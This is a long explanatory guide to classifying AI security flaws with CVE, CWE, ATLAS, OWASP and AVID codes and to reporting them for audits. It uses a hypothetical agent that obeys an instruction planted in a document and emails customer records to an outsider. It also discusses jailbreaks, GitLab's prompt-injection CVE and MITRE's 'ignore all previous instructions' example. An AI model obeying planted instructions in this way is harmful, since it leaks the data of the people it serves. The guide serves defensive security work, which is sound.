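# Classifying AI security vulnerabilities and reporting them in audit terms

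## What the different codes are for

Security classification means describing a failure in a computer system with codes from public lists, so that strangers can tell whether they are discussing the same problem. Ordinary software has had such lists since 1999. AI systems, and above all language models (systems that read and write text), now have several of their own. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) covers types of design mistake. MITRE ATLAS covers attackers' methods, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks that practitioners worry about most, and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has codes for the resulting harm. Auditors instead work from the standards, contracts and laws that set out what an organisation has to do.

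A single failure can therefore collect four or five codes, and none of them is a translation of another.

### One failure, several descriptions

A hypothetical company has an AI assistant that reads incoming documents and can send email. The assistant is an agent, meaning an AI system that can use tools and take actions as well as produce text. A tester plants an instruction in a document and gives the document to the assistant 40 times. In 12 trials, the assistant follows the instruction and sends customer records to an outsider.

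The engineer who has to repair the assistant wants to know why a document could steer it. The risk manager wants to know how this risk compares with others and what it could cost. The auditor wants to know only which safeguard should have caught the email, whether it existed and worked, and where the evidence is. Their reports might be titled "model obeys text in documents", "customer data leak through AI assistant" and "no approval step for outgoing email". All three titles are accurate, but someone who received the reports in separate spreadsheets could easily count three problems instead of one.

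Security teams ran into this problem long before language models. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes the trouble that MITRE, an American non-profit that does technical work for the government, had in getting its own security tools to work together. An intrusion detector represents a flaw by the traffic an attack produces, a scanner by the probe that detects it, and a taxonomy by the type of fault behind it. The company that owns the network represents it in terms of its own set-up and security policy. One flaw in a file-sharing system, known since 1991, was called "nfs-guess" in one database and "NFS file handle guessing check" in another, while a public advisory grouped it with several other flaws. Mann and Christey could not tell how many flaws that file-sharing system had, because one scanner had 13 probes that all pointed to the same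 6 advisories, one database returned 20 hits, and another returned 4.

*A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, lists the names that a dozen organisations had used in 1998 for one well-known flaw in a web phonebook program, ranging from "http_escshellcmd" to "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". If twelve organisations each keep their own list, linking every list to every other takes 66 tables, all of which somebody has to maintain, while linking each list to one shared list takes twelve.

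A shared code lets two people or two tools refer to a flaw and know that they mean the same one. The CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) describes this benefit in terms of time and money. The benefit is modest, because two people can agree on a code and still disagree about how serious the failure is, who should pay for the repair, or whether a safeguard failed.

Another argument for common terms in AI security comes from the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), which reports from its own experience that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. It recommends ATLAS to help with this. The claim about overlooked risks is easy to believe, but the one about checkbox exercises is less certain, because people turn shared lists into checkboxes too. Security teams already use the OWASP list as a coverage checklist, according to Real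 Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and such a checklist is useful for finding known risks.

### The basic terms

Ordinary software can have a flaw much like the assistant's. For example, an online shop's search box might pass whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. A tester could then type database code instead of a product name and get back other customers' orders.

A *finding* is a documented result of a test or incident that shows a system fails in a particular way. For the shop, it is the tester's record of what they typed, which version of the software they tested and what it returned. For the assistant, it is the record of all 40 trials, including the 28 in which the assistant did not follow the instruction.

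A *weakness* is a general type of mistake that can lead to vulnerabilities. The shop's weakness is SQL injection, a mistake programmers have made in a great many products. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes how a program reads an input, fails to check it properly for dangerous characters, inserts it into a query and sends the query to the database server, which then processes it. The assistant's weakness is that it does not reliably separate text it should only read from text it should obey.

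A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a particular product that someone can exploit to cause harm. In the shop example, it is the faulty search box in that version of the software, which one patch can fix. In a 2023 AI incident from MITRE's case studies, an attacker could use malicious websites, read through ChatGPT's plugins, to take control of a chat session and extract its history. Whether the hypothetical assistant has a vulnerability in this sense is not obvious and depends partly on whose definition applies.

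Official definitions of "vulnerability" differ. The CVE Program's *Terminology* limits it to a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that results from a weakness and harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. One of several definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. By that definition, the missing approval step for outgoing email could be a vulnerability in its own right. The AVID project uses the word even more broadly. The OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database* describes a vulnerability in AVID's database as high-level evidence that an AI system fails in some way. AVID's first entry concerns gender bias in a language model, a failure that involves no attacker.

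Mann and Christey described a version of this difficulty in 1999 and compared it with naming animals. People expect a list of species to include "grizzly bear", and they know that "bear" is too broad and "Kodiak bear" too narrow. They have no such expectation for a list of vulnerabilities, which might contain "buffer overflow", a mistake found in many programs, or one fault in one version of one program. Using *weakness* for the broad sense and *vulnerability* for the narrow one removes most of the confusion, but many security reports do not make this distinction.

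A *technique* is a way for an attacker to reach a goal. An attacker might submit database code to the shop through a public web form, or hide an instruction in a document that the assistant will read. The weakness exists even if nobody attacks, and an engineer can sometimes block a technique, for example by screening incoming documents, without fixing the weakness.

A *risk list* is a short ranked list of risk categories, each called a risk-list entry. "Injection" is a long-standing entry on OWASP's list for web applications, and the shop example belongs in that category. "Prompt injection", in which a language model wrongly follows text from a user or an outside source as an instruction, is first on the 2026 list for language-model applications. These categories are deliberately broad because they are meant to direct attention.

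An *effect* is what went wrong as seen from outside, and an effect code labels it. The shop disclosed customers' orders, and the assistant sent customer records to an outsider. These effects are nearly the same, but the repairs have little in common.

A *control* is a safeguard that an organisation operates and an auditor can check. For the shop, it could be a rule that a second programmer reviews every change before release, with the review kept on file. For the assistant, it could be a rule that a member of staff approves any email to an address outside the company. A *requirement* is a statement in a law, standard or contract against which someone judges the organisation. The shop's contract with its payment provider might require it to fix serious flaws within thirty days. The assistant's owner might have a contract with a client that forbids disclosing the client's records to third parties.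 Organisations use controls to try to meet requirements, but they can have a control and still miss the requirement, for example if a member of staff approves an email without reading it and the email discloses the client's records.

### Which list to use for which question

| Question | Where the code comes from | Who runs it | Plain answer for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong in the design? | CWE | MITRE, with US government sponsorship | It can obey text that it should only read |
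| What did the attacker do? | MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, with outside partners | Planted an instruction in a document |
| Which known risk is it? | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP, through volunteers | Prompt injection |
| What resulted? | AVID taxonomy, effect view | The AVID community | Customer records reached an outsider |
| Which control should have stopped it? | The control framework that the auditor uses | Varies with the audit | Approval before email leaves the company |

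The table omits the best-known list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), because each CVE identifier refers to one particular vulnerability. CVE-2014-0160, for example, is the Heartbleed flaw. Codes in the other lists refer to types of failure, so thousands of unrelated findings can share one code.

Some findings leave rows of the table empty. The gender bias in AVID's first entry has a measured effect, but nobody attacked the model, so there is no technique to record. An analyst also cannot infer one row from another. Someone who knows that customer records leaked still has to find out how, and even knowing that somebody planted an instruction does not identify the missing control. Some organisations publish crosswalks, tables that link the entries of one list to those of another, but these can only suggest where to look, and the facts have to come from the finding.

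### How the lists came about

Different people built each of these lists for a different audience over about 24 years, and nobody designed them as a set. This is a large part of why they fit together imperfectly.

CVE came first. Mann and Christey proposed it in a paper at a Purdue University workshop in January 1999, and MITRE opened the list to the public that September with 321 entries. Mann and Christey deliberately kept the proposal modest, describing CVE as a "logical bridge" between databases "and nothing more". They pointed out that chemists had a plain list of 33 elements in 1787, more than eighty years before Mendeleev's periodic table, and that security specialists could likewise name flaws before agreeing how to classify them. Some problems were still hard to name. Martin and colleagues recount that MITRE received roughly 8,400 older reports in 2000 and set aside 1,100 for further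 study. Many of those concerned insecure configurations, which people could describe at several levels of detail. An AI assistant with permission to email anyone in the world looks more like an insecure configuration than a coding error.

For years MITRE assigned nearly all the identifiers itself. Since 2016 it has shared the work with numbering authorities, mostly software companies and other organisations that volunteer to assign identifiers for flaws within an agreed scope. The anniversary report counts 408 of them in September 2024. MITRE is still the programme's secretariat, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds the programme. That dependence on one sponsor caused a panic in 2025, when the contract was about to run out. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield) reports that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract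 to remove the looming expiry. Attention has since moved to the quality of the records. In September 2026 CISA published a plan for improving CVE data as the number of records surges. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) covers the plan and experts' doubts about it. The same month the programme's board discussed records that put several distinct vulnerabilities under one identifier. It asked for "should" to be changed to "must" wherever the rules call for one vulnerability per identifier (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

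CWE grew out of the classification that CVE had put off. MITRE's staff had sorted CVE entries into groups for their own use, but the groups were too rough for companies selling tools that inspect code. In 2005, according to MITRE's *History* of the list, they derived 290 types of weakness from more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities, and MITRE first released CWE in 2006. It added hardware weaknesses in 2020 but did not add a view gathering the weaknesses common in AI products until April 2026. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). CISA sponsors this list too.

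ATLAS was the first of the group designed for AI. In October 2020, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE had built with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. It was meant for security analysts, and MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its existing catalogue of attackers' behaviour against ordinary computer networks. The matrix was renamed ATLAS with its second version in spring 2021. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* suggests that the worries at the time were stolen models, corrupted training data and inputs crafted to fool a classifier. MITRE later added more attacks on language models, drawing on incidents from 2023.

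AVID covers more than security. The volunteer community that founded it wanted one taxonomy that engineers, product teams and policy staff could all use, and gave it two views. Majumdar's *Introducing AVID v0.1* explains that the effect view is for auditors and divides harms into security, ethics and performance, while the lifecycle view is for developers and follows the steps of building an AI system. The first release had 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports, the earliest numbered with the year 2022. This is far fewer than the almost 29,000 records CVE published in 2023 alone.

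OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a foundation best known for its ranked list of web risks. Its first list for language models began in spring 2023 as a weekend project by Steve Wilson, a security executive who had found no comprehensive resource on language-model vulnerabilities. He wrote a draft alone, and the foundation approved the project in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Version 1.0 was out by 3 August, when *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!* (Paganini, 2023) reported it. By then, according to OWASP, nearly 500 experts had joined the project, more than 125 of them as active contributors. Their main intended readers were developers, data scientists and security experts who build applications on top of language models, and did not include auditors.

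Use of all five is mostly voluntary. A company can ignore CWE or ATLAS without breaking any rule, unless a regulator or customer requires it to use one of them. CVE has been required in this way. NIST recommended it to US agencies in 2002, and the CVE Program's *History* records that in June 2004 the US Defense Information Systems Agency issued an order requiring certain security products to use CVE identifiers. The European Union's NIS 2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, also mentions CVE by name.

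## Deciding whether a finding counts as a vulnerability

Someone has to decide whether a finding is a vulnerability before looking up other codes for it. This decision largely determines where the report goes. A vulnerability in a public product can get a CVE identifier, which customers' security tools can track. A failure that falls outside the definition may go to the developer's safety team, to a database such as AVID, or nowhere.

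### The CVE definition

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) contains the current definition of a vulnerability, which took effect on 25 August and binds every numbering authority. The first part of the definition describes a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the data. Integrity means that nobody can alter the data or the system without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. The second part describes a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a written or unwritten security policy.

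The semicolon leaves it unclear whether the second half restates or widens the first. This seldom matters for ordinary software, but it matters more for a language model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests, because one could call the list of forbidden requests a security policy.

Most of the tests that go with the definition are recommendations, so an authority can depart from them if it has a reason. Authorities should count behaviour as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other authorities should agree. An authority that still cannot decide after an honest effort should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem. A reporter with a borderline case can cite that last rule.

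### Four cases

| Finding | Exploitable weakness in a product? | Harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability? | Vulnerability under the CVE rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal bug in an AI tool | Yes | Yes, files outside the permitted folder | Yes |
| Assistant that emails customer records to an outsider | Yes | Yes, confidentiality | Yes, but no identifier if the product was never public |
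| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Exploitable, but people disagree on whether it is a weakness | Usually none | Usually not |
| Biased output | No attacker involved | None | No |

A path traversal bug lets an attacker supply a file name that leads out of the folder a program is supposed to use. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* mentions one in DB-GPT, an open-source tool that connects language models to databases. The bug meets every part of the definition of a vulnerability, regardless of the language model. The CVE Program also forbids authorities from deciding whether to assign an identifier solely because a product uses AI.

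The hypothetical assistant from the previous section also meets the definition, because the tester exploited its weakness and customer records reached an outsider. GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, had a closely similar vulnerability. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a kind of discussion thread). CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the vulnerability as CVE-2024-3303, with exact ranges of affected versions.

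The assistant might still not get an identifier. Authorities should not assign one to a product that was never publicly available, which rules out an assistant that the company built only for its own staff. If the company bought the assistant from a vendor, the tester has to find out who chose to let it email anyone in the world. An authority should count a default setting as a vulnerability if the setting directly enables exploitation or makes the product behave in surprising ways. But if the vendor shipped the assistant with outside email switched off, and the company's administrator followed the manual and switched it on, the setting itself should not count.

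The tester must also decide whether to report one vulnerability or two. The model obeys a planted instruction, and the email tool sends messages without approval. Authorities should give separate identifiers to flaws that can be fixed independently, and one identifier if they are unsure. An approval step would stop this leak without any change to the model, which supports using two identifiers. But the leak in the test needed both conditions, so one identifier seems safer.

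A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The CVE rules don't exclude hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and which customers reach over the internet. The rules even include a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. But it can be hard to show that a jailbreak causes harm. If a user gets a model to write an insulting poem, no data leaks and nothing stops working, so the reporter would have to rely on the definition's clause about security policy and argue that the provider's content rules are such a policy. If the same jailbreak gets the model to run code on the provider's server or reveal another customer's conversation, the first half of the definition applies and the reporter doesn't need that argument.

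Suppose a recruitment model produces biased output, scoring identical applications lower when the applicant has a woman's name. The finding doesn't meet the CVE definition because nobody has exploited anything and the model has neither leaked nor altered data. It needs to be reported elsewhere, even though the bias could do far more damage than many path traversal bugs. The finding might qualify if an attacker had tampered with the training data to produce the bias, since authorities may count a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

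### What the CVE programme has published on AI

The CVE Program published guidance on AI on 18 February 2025, in a blog post titled "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities". In August 2024, its AI working group was collecting real cases to work out which AI problems were in scope, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2024). That December, a board member warned that outside organisations might shape the scope if the programme did not set limits soon (CVE Board, 2024). The group that works on AI entries in CWE commented on the post, and the CVE Program kept collecting feedback after publication.

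The post did not settle the matter, and by October 2025 the working group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. It was meant to clarify when to assign identifiers to prompt injection and to bugs that can run an attacker's code when a model file is loaded. The group told the board that most problems arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves. Board members discussed whether to publish a white paper or another blog post, and the CVE Program noted a need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

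The August 2026 version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* changed how authorities should treat attacks that evade a detector. Under the 2024 version, such an attack could count if, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. Under the 2026 version, which drops that example, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the implementation has a specific flaw. The 2026 version did not change the definition of a vulnerability or add a rule specific to AI.

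For the assistant, a filter for incoming documents would not have a vulnerability merely because it missed the tester's document, but the leak would still count as one. For jailbreaks, the new wording helps providers, who can argue that training a model to refuse is a mitigation everyone knows is imperfect. A critic could reply that a defence is fundamentally ineffective if one prompt defeats it nine times out of ten. The rules do not give a threshold for fundamental ineffectiveness.

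Earlier practice was inconsistent. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, compare flaws in two security products that used machine learning. An attack on Proofpoint's system, in which an attacker builds a copy of the model, received a CVE identifier. A method of evading Cylance's malware detector received a public note from CERT, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, but no CVE identifier.

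### Hosted models and flaws without a patch

The GitLab record lists the versions an administrator needs to replace. A customer of a hosted model often has no version number to check. The provider can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without telling anyone, and Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once the provider has fixed it. The provider could then say that the reporter was mistaken, and the reporter would have little evidence except saved outputs.

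The CVE rules allow for this to some extent. A record must identify at least one affected product, but it can do so with details such as the supplier, product name and dates. A reporter could, for example, list a named service between 3 and 10 March. This is less useful than a version number, because the service may have changed during that period, but it is enough for a record.

Provider policy is often the larger obstacle. OpenAI is a numbering authority for its own products, so it gets the first chance to decide on reports about them. Its published policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses and directs reporters to separate safety channels. OpenAI also generally does not reserve identifiers for problems on its own servers. This second exclusion is hard to reconcile with the CVE Program's ban on deciding by type of technology, which gives "cloud" as an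 example. OpenAI could answer that it excludes these problems because customers have nothing to install when it repairs its own servers, not because of the type of technology.

If a finding is already public and the responsible authority declines to assign it an identifier, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a root must make its own decision. If the root decides that the finding is a vulnerability, it must direct another authority to assign the identifier. This route could help someone who has extracted other customers' data from a hosted model, but it is unlikely to help with the insulting poem.

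Some flaws in models can't be patched in the usual sense. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture and redefining its purpose among the possible remedies, and any of these can take a long time. Authorities should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. Incomplete fixes are harder to handle. Suppose retraining cuts the assistant's failure rate from 30% to 3%. Under the rules, an authority may treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old identifier. Either way, calling the flaw "fixed" in the report would be misleading.

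### Measuring a failure rate

The shop's search box from the previous section fails every time someone types the right characters. But language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same document can cause a leak on one attempt and a harmless summary on the next. Cattell and colleagues write that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and argue that reports about them must meet a standard of statistical validity.

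The tester saw 12 leaks in 40 trials, which is 30%. Another 40 trials would probably give a somewhat different number, so the report should also give a range. A common choice is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

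For the assistant, this comes to (0.348 ± 0.150) / 1.096, or about 18% to 45%. If many testers each ran 40 trials and calculated the interval this way, roughly 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a nearly identical 16% to 44%. But it breaks down when a tester sees no failures, because it then gives a range of 0% to 0%.

That case comes up whenever someone tests a repair. If the company changes the assistant and sees no leaks in 40 new trials, the Wilson interval still extends to about 9%. If it sees 6 leaks instead of 12, the interval is roughly 7% to 29%, which overlaps with the original one. The evidence that the repair had any effect would then be weak, even though the company might report that it has halved the problem.

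The interval accounts only for random variation between trials. It is valid only if each trial started with no memory of earlier ones and the assistant did not change during the test. It also applies only to this document. Another wording of the planted instruction might work 2% or 90% of the time, and a real attacker would look for the wording that works best.

Under the definition, a finding counts as a vulnerability if somebody can exploit the weakness, and one genuine leak shows that they can, whatever the leak rate. Even a low rate may offer little protection, because attackers can try again. At 18% per attempt, the chance of at least one leak in ten independent attempts is about 86%, and at 30% it is about 97%.

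A finding of bias requires a comparison between groups, so one applicant's low score is almost no evidence of it. If the recruitment model rejects 30% of women and 25% of equally qualified men, a tester needs about 1,250 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cattell and colleagues similarly argue that a report of one email missed by a spam filter is of little use, and that even thousands of missed emails may not matter much, but that an easy way to get past the filter does matter.

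### What to put in the report

The tester should record enough for a stranger to repeat the test and reach their own decision about the definition. For the assistant, that means:

- the supplier, the product and its version, or the dates and times of the trials if there is no visible version
- the exact document, any other instructions the assistant had, and the model settings that the tester could see
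- which tools and permissions the assistant had, and which of them were on by default
- what the tester counted as a failure, preferably decided before the first trial
- the result as "12 of 40 trials (30%, 95% interval 18% to 45%)", with the outputs of all 40
- which data reached whom, and which security rule that broke

The assistant leaked customer data 12 times but usually did not, so "The assistant leaks customer data" is too strong and "The assistant may leak customer data" is too weak. The judgement that the finding is a vulnerability belongs in a separate sentence with its reasons, so that a reader who defines the term differently can reject it and keep the rest.

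The CVE Program asks for similar evidence in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial scheme for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Participants must supply reproducible evidence and have a human validate each finding.

### The dispute over the definition

Some people, most prominently Jonathan Spring of CISA, think the existing rules are good enough because AI systems are software. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* cites a 2023 piece by Spring and Christine Lai, "Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception", and a VulnCon 2026 contribution called "AI Systems Are Software Systems". MITRE also gives this view some support by noting that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve weaknesses common in all kinds of software.

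NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a more detailed case. In an SQL injection like the shop's, the fault lies with the application, not the database, which answered the queries as designed. NVIDIA argues that a model responding to a hostile prompt is likewise working as designed, and that the application should have limited the damage. It also argues that nearly all models are open to the same families of attack, so an identifier for each model would only repeat what everybody knows. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because those particular files are compromised and users can avoid them.

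This works well for the assistant, where an approval step in the application would have stopped the email. The comparison with databases is weaker than it looks, though, because programmers have a dependable way to keep a visitor's text separate from database commands, and language models have no equivalent that works every time. This difference affects how many identifiers are assigned under the CVE rules. Each application that uses another product's functionality insecurely gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use it, but one identifier has to cover them all if there isn't. When an authority is unsure, it should assign separate ones, which fits the GitLab case. NVIDIA's point about repetition also leaves out differences between models. A buyer would want to know if one model follows the planted instruction 30% of the time and another 2%.

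Cattell and colleagues, in the other camp, propose a broader term, *flaw*, for any unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. Developers would state both in an extended version of the model card, a document that describes what a model is for, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The recruitment model would have a flaw if its developer had presented it as a fair judge of applications, whether or not an attacker was involved.

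The weakness of this proposal is that developers write the standard they are judged by, so a vague or narrow model card would leave fewer flaws to report. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by letting the scope expand to common uses the developer did not foresee. They also concede that bias reports are hard to judge. A report may rest on a skewed sample, and a vendor can reject a sound report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check.

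In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, Pispa and Halunen extend the term "vulnerability" to cover damage to qualities such as fairness, accuracy and safety. They add a seven-step scale running from a system that works correctly to one that acts outside its intended bounds under an attacker's direction.

Halunen also wrote *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* with Lauri Tuovinen, and it fits neither camp neatly. They find no consensus on what "AI vulnerability" means, and note that a jailbreak can be seen either as exploiting a vulnerability or as simply using a general-purpose tool in a way the developer had arbitrarily restricted. But they also criticise AVID for defining vulnerability too broadly. Its entries included ChatGPT's failure to follow instructions about word choice, and a faked video of Ukraine's president, which arguably involved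 no failure of the AI. In November 2023, they searched six databases for cases in which someone had deliberately exploited an AI component and caused real harm, and found only six incidents that fully met their criteria.

AVID used to publish broad vulnerability entries alongside its reports, which each document one example. In 2026 it added 277 reports and announced that it would not add vulnerabilities for the time being. Majumdar says this is because the community has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and AVID wants to work with others on a standard definition. Older vulnerability entries remain in the database as legacy records. A tester can therefore submit the assistant, the jailbreak or another failure of a general-purpose AI system to AVID as a report without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability.

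## Naming the underlying weakness with CWE

The report should name the mistake an engineer has to repair, whether or not the assistant's failure gets a CVE identifier. CWE has codes for such mistakes, and anyone can use them. A keyword search isn't enough to choose the right one. Searching for "prompt injection" leads to an entry that fits the assistant's failure, but suppliers have also put AI codes on flaws that had little or nothing to do with a language model.

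### How CWE is organised

CWE describes mistakes at four levels of detail, which MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines roughly as follows:

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The broadest theme | CWE-707, improper neutralization |
| Class | Very abstract, usually independent of any language or technology | CWE-77, command injection |
| Base | Detailed enough to suggest ways to detect and prevent the mistake | CWE-78, operating-system command injection |
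| Variant | Limited to a certain type of product, usually one language or technology | CWE-95, eval injection |

All four examples involve a failure to neutralize input, which means making it harmless before it reaches a component that might treat it as a command. CWE-77 covers any program that builds a command from outside text without neutralizing it. CWE-78 covers only operating system commands, and CWE-95 covers only text passed to a function such as "eval", which runs it as code. The online shop's SQL injection is CWE-89, another base weakness.

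The list also contains *groupings*, which collect weaknesses that have something in common, and *views*, which are selections from the list for a particular audience or purpose. MITRE called groupings "categories" until October 2026. It changed the name because people confused categories with classes, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026).

Groupings and views have numbers that look like weakness codes, but MITRE prohibits using them for a vulnerability because they do not describe a mistake. CWE-1446, for example, is a grouping named "Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology". Someone in a hurry might assign it to the assistant's vulnerability, and MITRE gives frequent misuse as one reason for the ban. An engineer who received that code would learn only that the problem involved AI.

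MITRE also labels each weakness as allowed, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited for use on real vulnerabilities.

### The four AI-specific weaknesses

The AI view that MITRE added in April 2026, view 1448 in CWE 4.20, contained 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list. Only four of the 17 are specific to AI:

| Code | The mistake in plain words | Level | Use on a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
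| CWE-1039 | The product does not properly handle input that someone has altered to make it recognise the wrong thing | Class | Allowed with review |
| CWE-1426 | The product does not adequately check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | Base | Discouraged |
| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that text from the developer's instructions | Base | Allowed |
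| CWE-1434 | The product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Base | Allowed |

CWE-1039, *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, dates from 2018. MITRE's entry gives the example of an attacker who alters a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. It also cites a real product in which altered biometric data got past the login check. The entry needs review because CWE has no base-level entries beneath it.

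MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* illustrates CWE-1427 with a small program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE codes. The program pastes whatever the user types into the prompt, so a user can type a code followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate poem about parrots. The suggested fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by a number, which works because valid input has a fixed format. The hypothetical assistant can't use such a rule, since a business document can contain almost any sentence, including legitimate instructions to a human reader.

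The entries are inconsistent about jailbreaks. MITRE uses jailbreaking a chatbot as an example under CWE-1039 and equates it with prompt injection, but under CWE-1427 it warns that a jailbreak may have a different root cause. CWE-1039 is probably the closer fit for the jailbreak that produces an insulting poem, if refusal training counts as a mechanism for recognising forbidden requests.

The trouble with CWE-1426 is that it sounds as though it covers almost any bad answer from a model. Members of MITRE's AI working group wrote the entry in June and July 2024. According to MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, they chose to publish it quickly and add to it later. MITRE discourages its use because people often misinterpret it and because the entry may change. MITRE suggests looking for a well-known weakness first, such as code injection (CWE-94) if the product runs the model's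 output as code. It suggests CWE-77 for most prompt injection, but CWE-1427, added four months after CWE-1426, is normally the better choice because it is a more specific child of CWE-77.

CWE-1434 covers settings such as *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. MITRE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters* gives the example of a coding assistant that runs at a temperature of 1.5 instead of the default 1, which makes it more likely to recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker who guesses one of the invented names can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for users to install it. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces the risk without removing it.

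When MITRE published this entry in September 2025, it knew of no clear example among CVE records. This may be because reports focus on the damage or because researchers can't see the settings. The assistant's tester could look for this weakness by repeating the 40 trials at a lower temperature. A large drop in leaks would suggest that the original setting contributed to them.

### Ordinary weaknesses in AI products

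The other 13 weaknesses in the view are common in all kinds of software. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* lists them in a second grouping, CWE-1447. The two groupings overlap, because MITRE also lists CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 in the second one.

Seven of the 13 weaknesses concern text that one component passes to another, including command injection, code injection and cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which a web page runs an attacker's script. These recur in AI products because developers check what users type but trust what the model returns. MITRE cites a graphical interface for ChatGPT that allowed cross-site scripting because it did not check the model's output. MITRE also compares many prompt injection cases to "second-order" SQL injection, in which a program stores hostile text and later builds a query from it as if the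 text were safe. In the AI version, the hostile text passes through the model first.

Loading a model file can also involve deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502), which means turning a stored file back into working objects without making sure its contents are valid. Developers often share models in file formats that can run code while loading, so loading a model from an unknown source can be as risky as running an unknown program.

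Agents add weaknesses related to permissions. An agent might have more access than its task requires (CWE-250), or perform an action without any check that the requester is allowed to perform it (CWE-862). It might also fetch a web address that an attacker chose, which is server-side request forgery (CWE-918). This is dangerous because the server can often reach internal systems that the attacker can't.

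The remaining two concern file handling. The DB-GPT bug mentioned earlier is path traversal (CWE-22), and the same flaw in a photo album application would get the same identifier.

### Choosing a code

A tester can find a suitable code in five steps:

1. Describe the cause in one sentence, leaving out the attack and the damage. In a podcast episode from May 2026, MITRE staff advised people to focus on the underlying weakness instead of the impact.
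2. Ask whether the cause is unique to AI. To find out, imagine that a hostile person writes the model's output. If the product would still be unsafe, it has an ordinary weakness, whatever else is wrong with it.
3. Work out which weakness came first. MITRE calls a weakness *primary* if it exists independently of others and *resultant* if it typically depends on them. A *chain* is a series of weaknesses that an attack has to reach one after another.
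4. Choose the most specific code that fits, preferably a base or variant. Overly broad codes are a common problem, according to the podcast, but MITRE also warns against forcing a specific code onto a flaw that it does not match.
5. Read the label and the usage notes before writing the code down.

For the assistant, the first sentence might be: "The assistant puts the text of incoming documents into its prompt in a way that lets the model mistake that text for instructions." This is nearly the definition of CWE-1427. In the second step, a hostile person in the model's place could also email customer records to anyone, so the assistant's access to email is a separate, ordinary weakness that needs its own code.

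CWE-1427 can still apply when an attacker plants the instruction in outside material. MITRE's notes recommend considering another code if the main concern is that the product took prompts from a third party it should not have trusted, but the assistant's job is to read outside documents, so accepting them was not the mistake.

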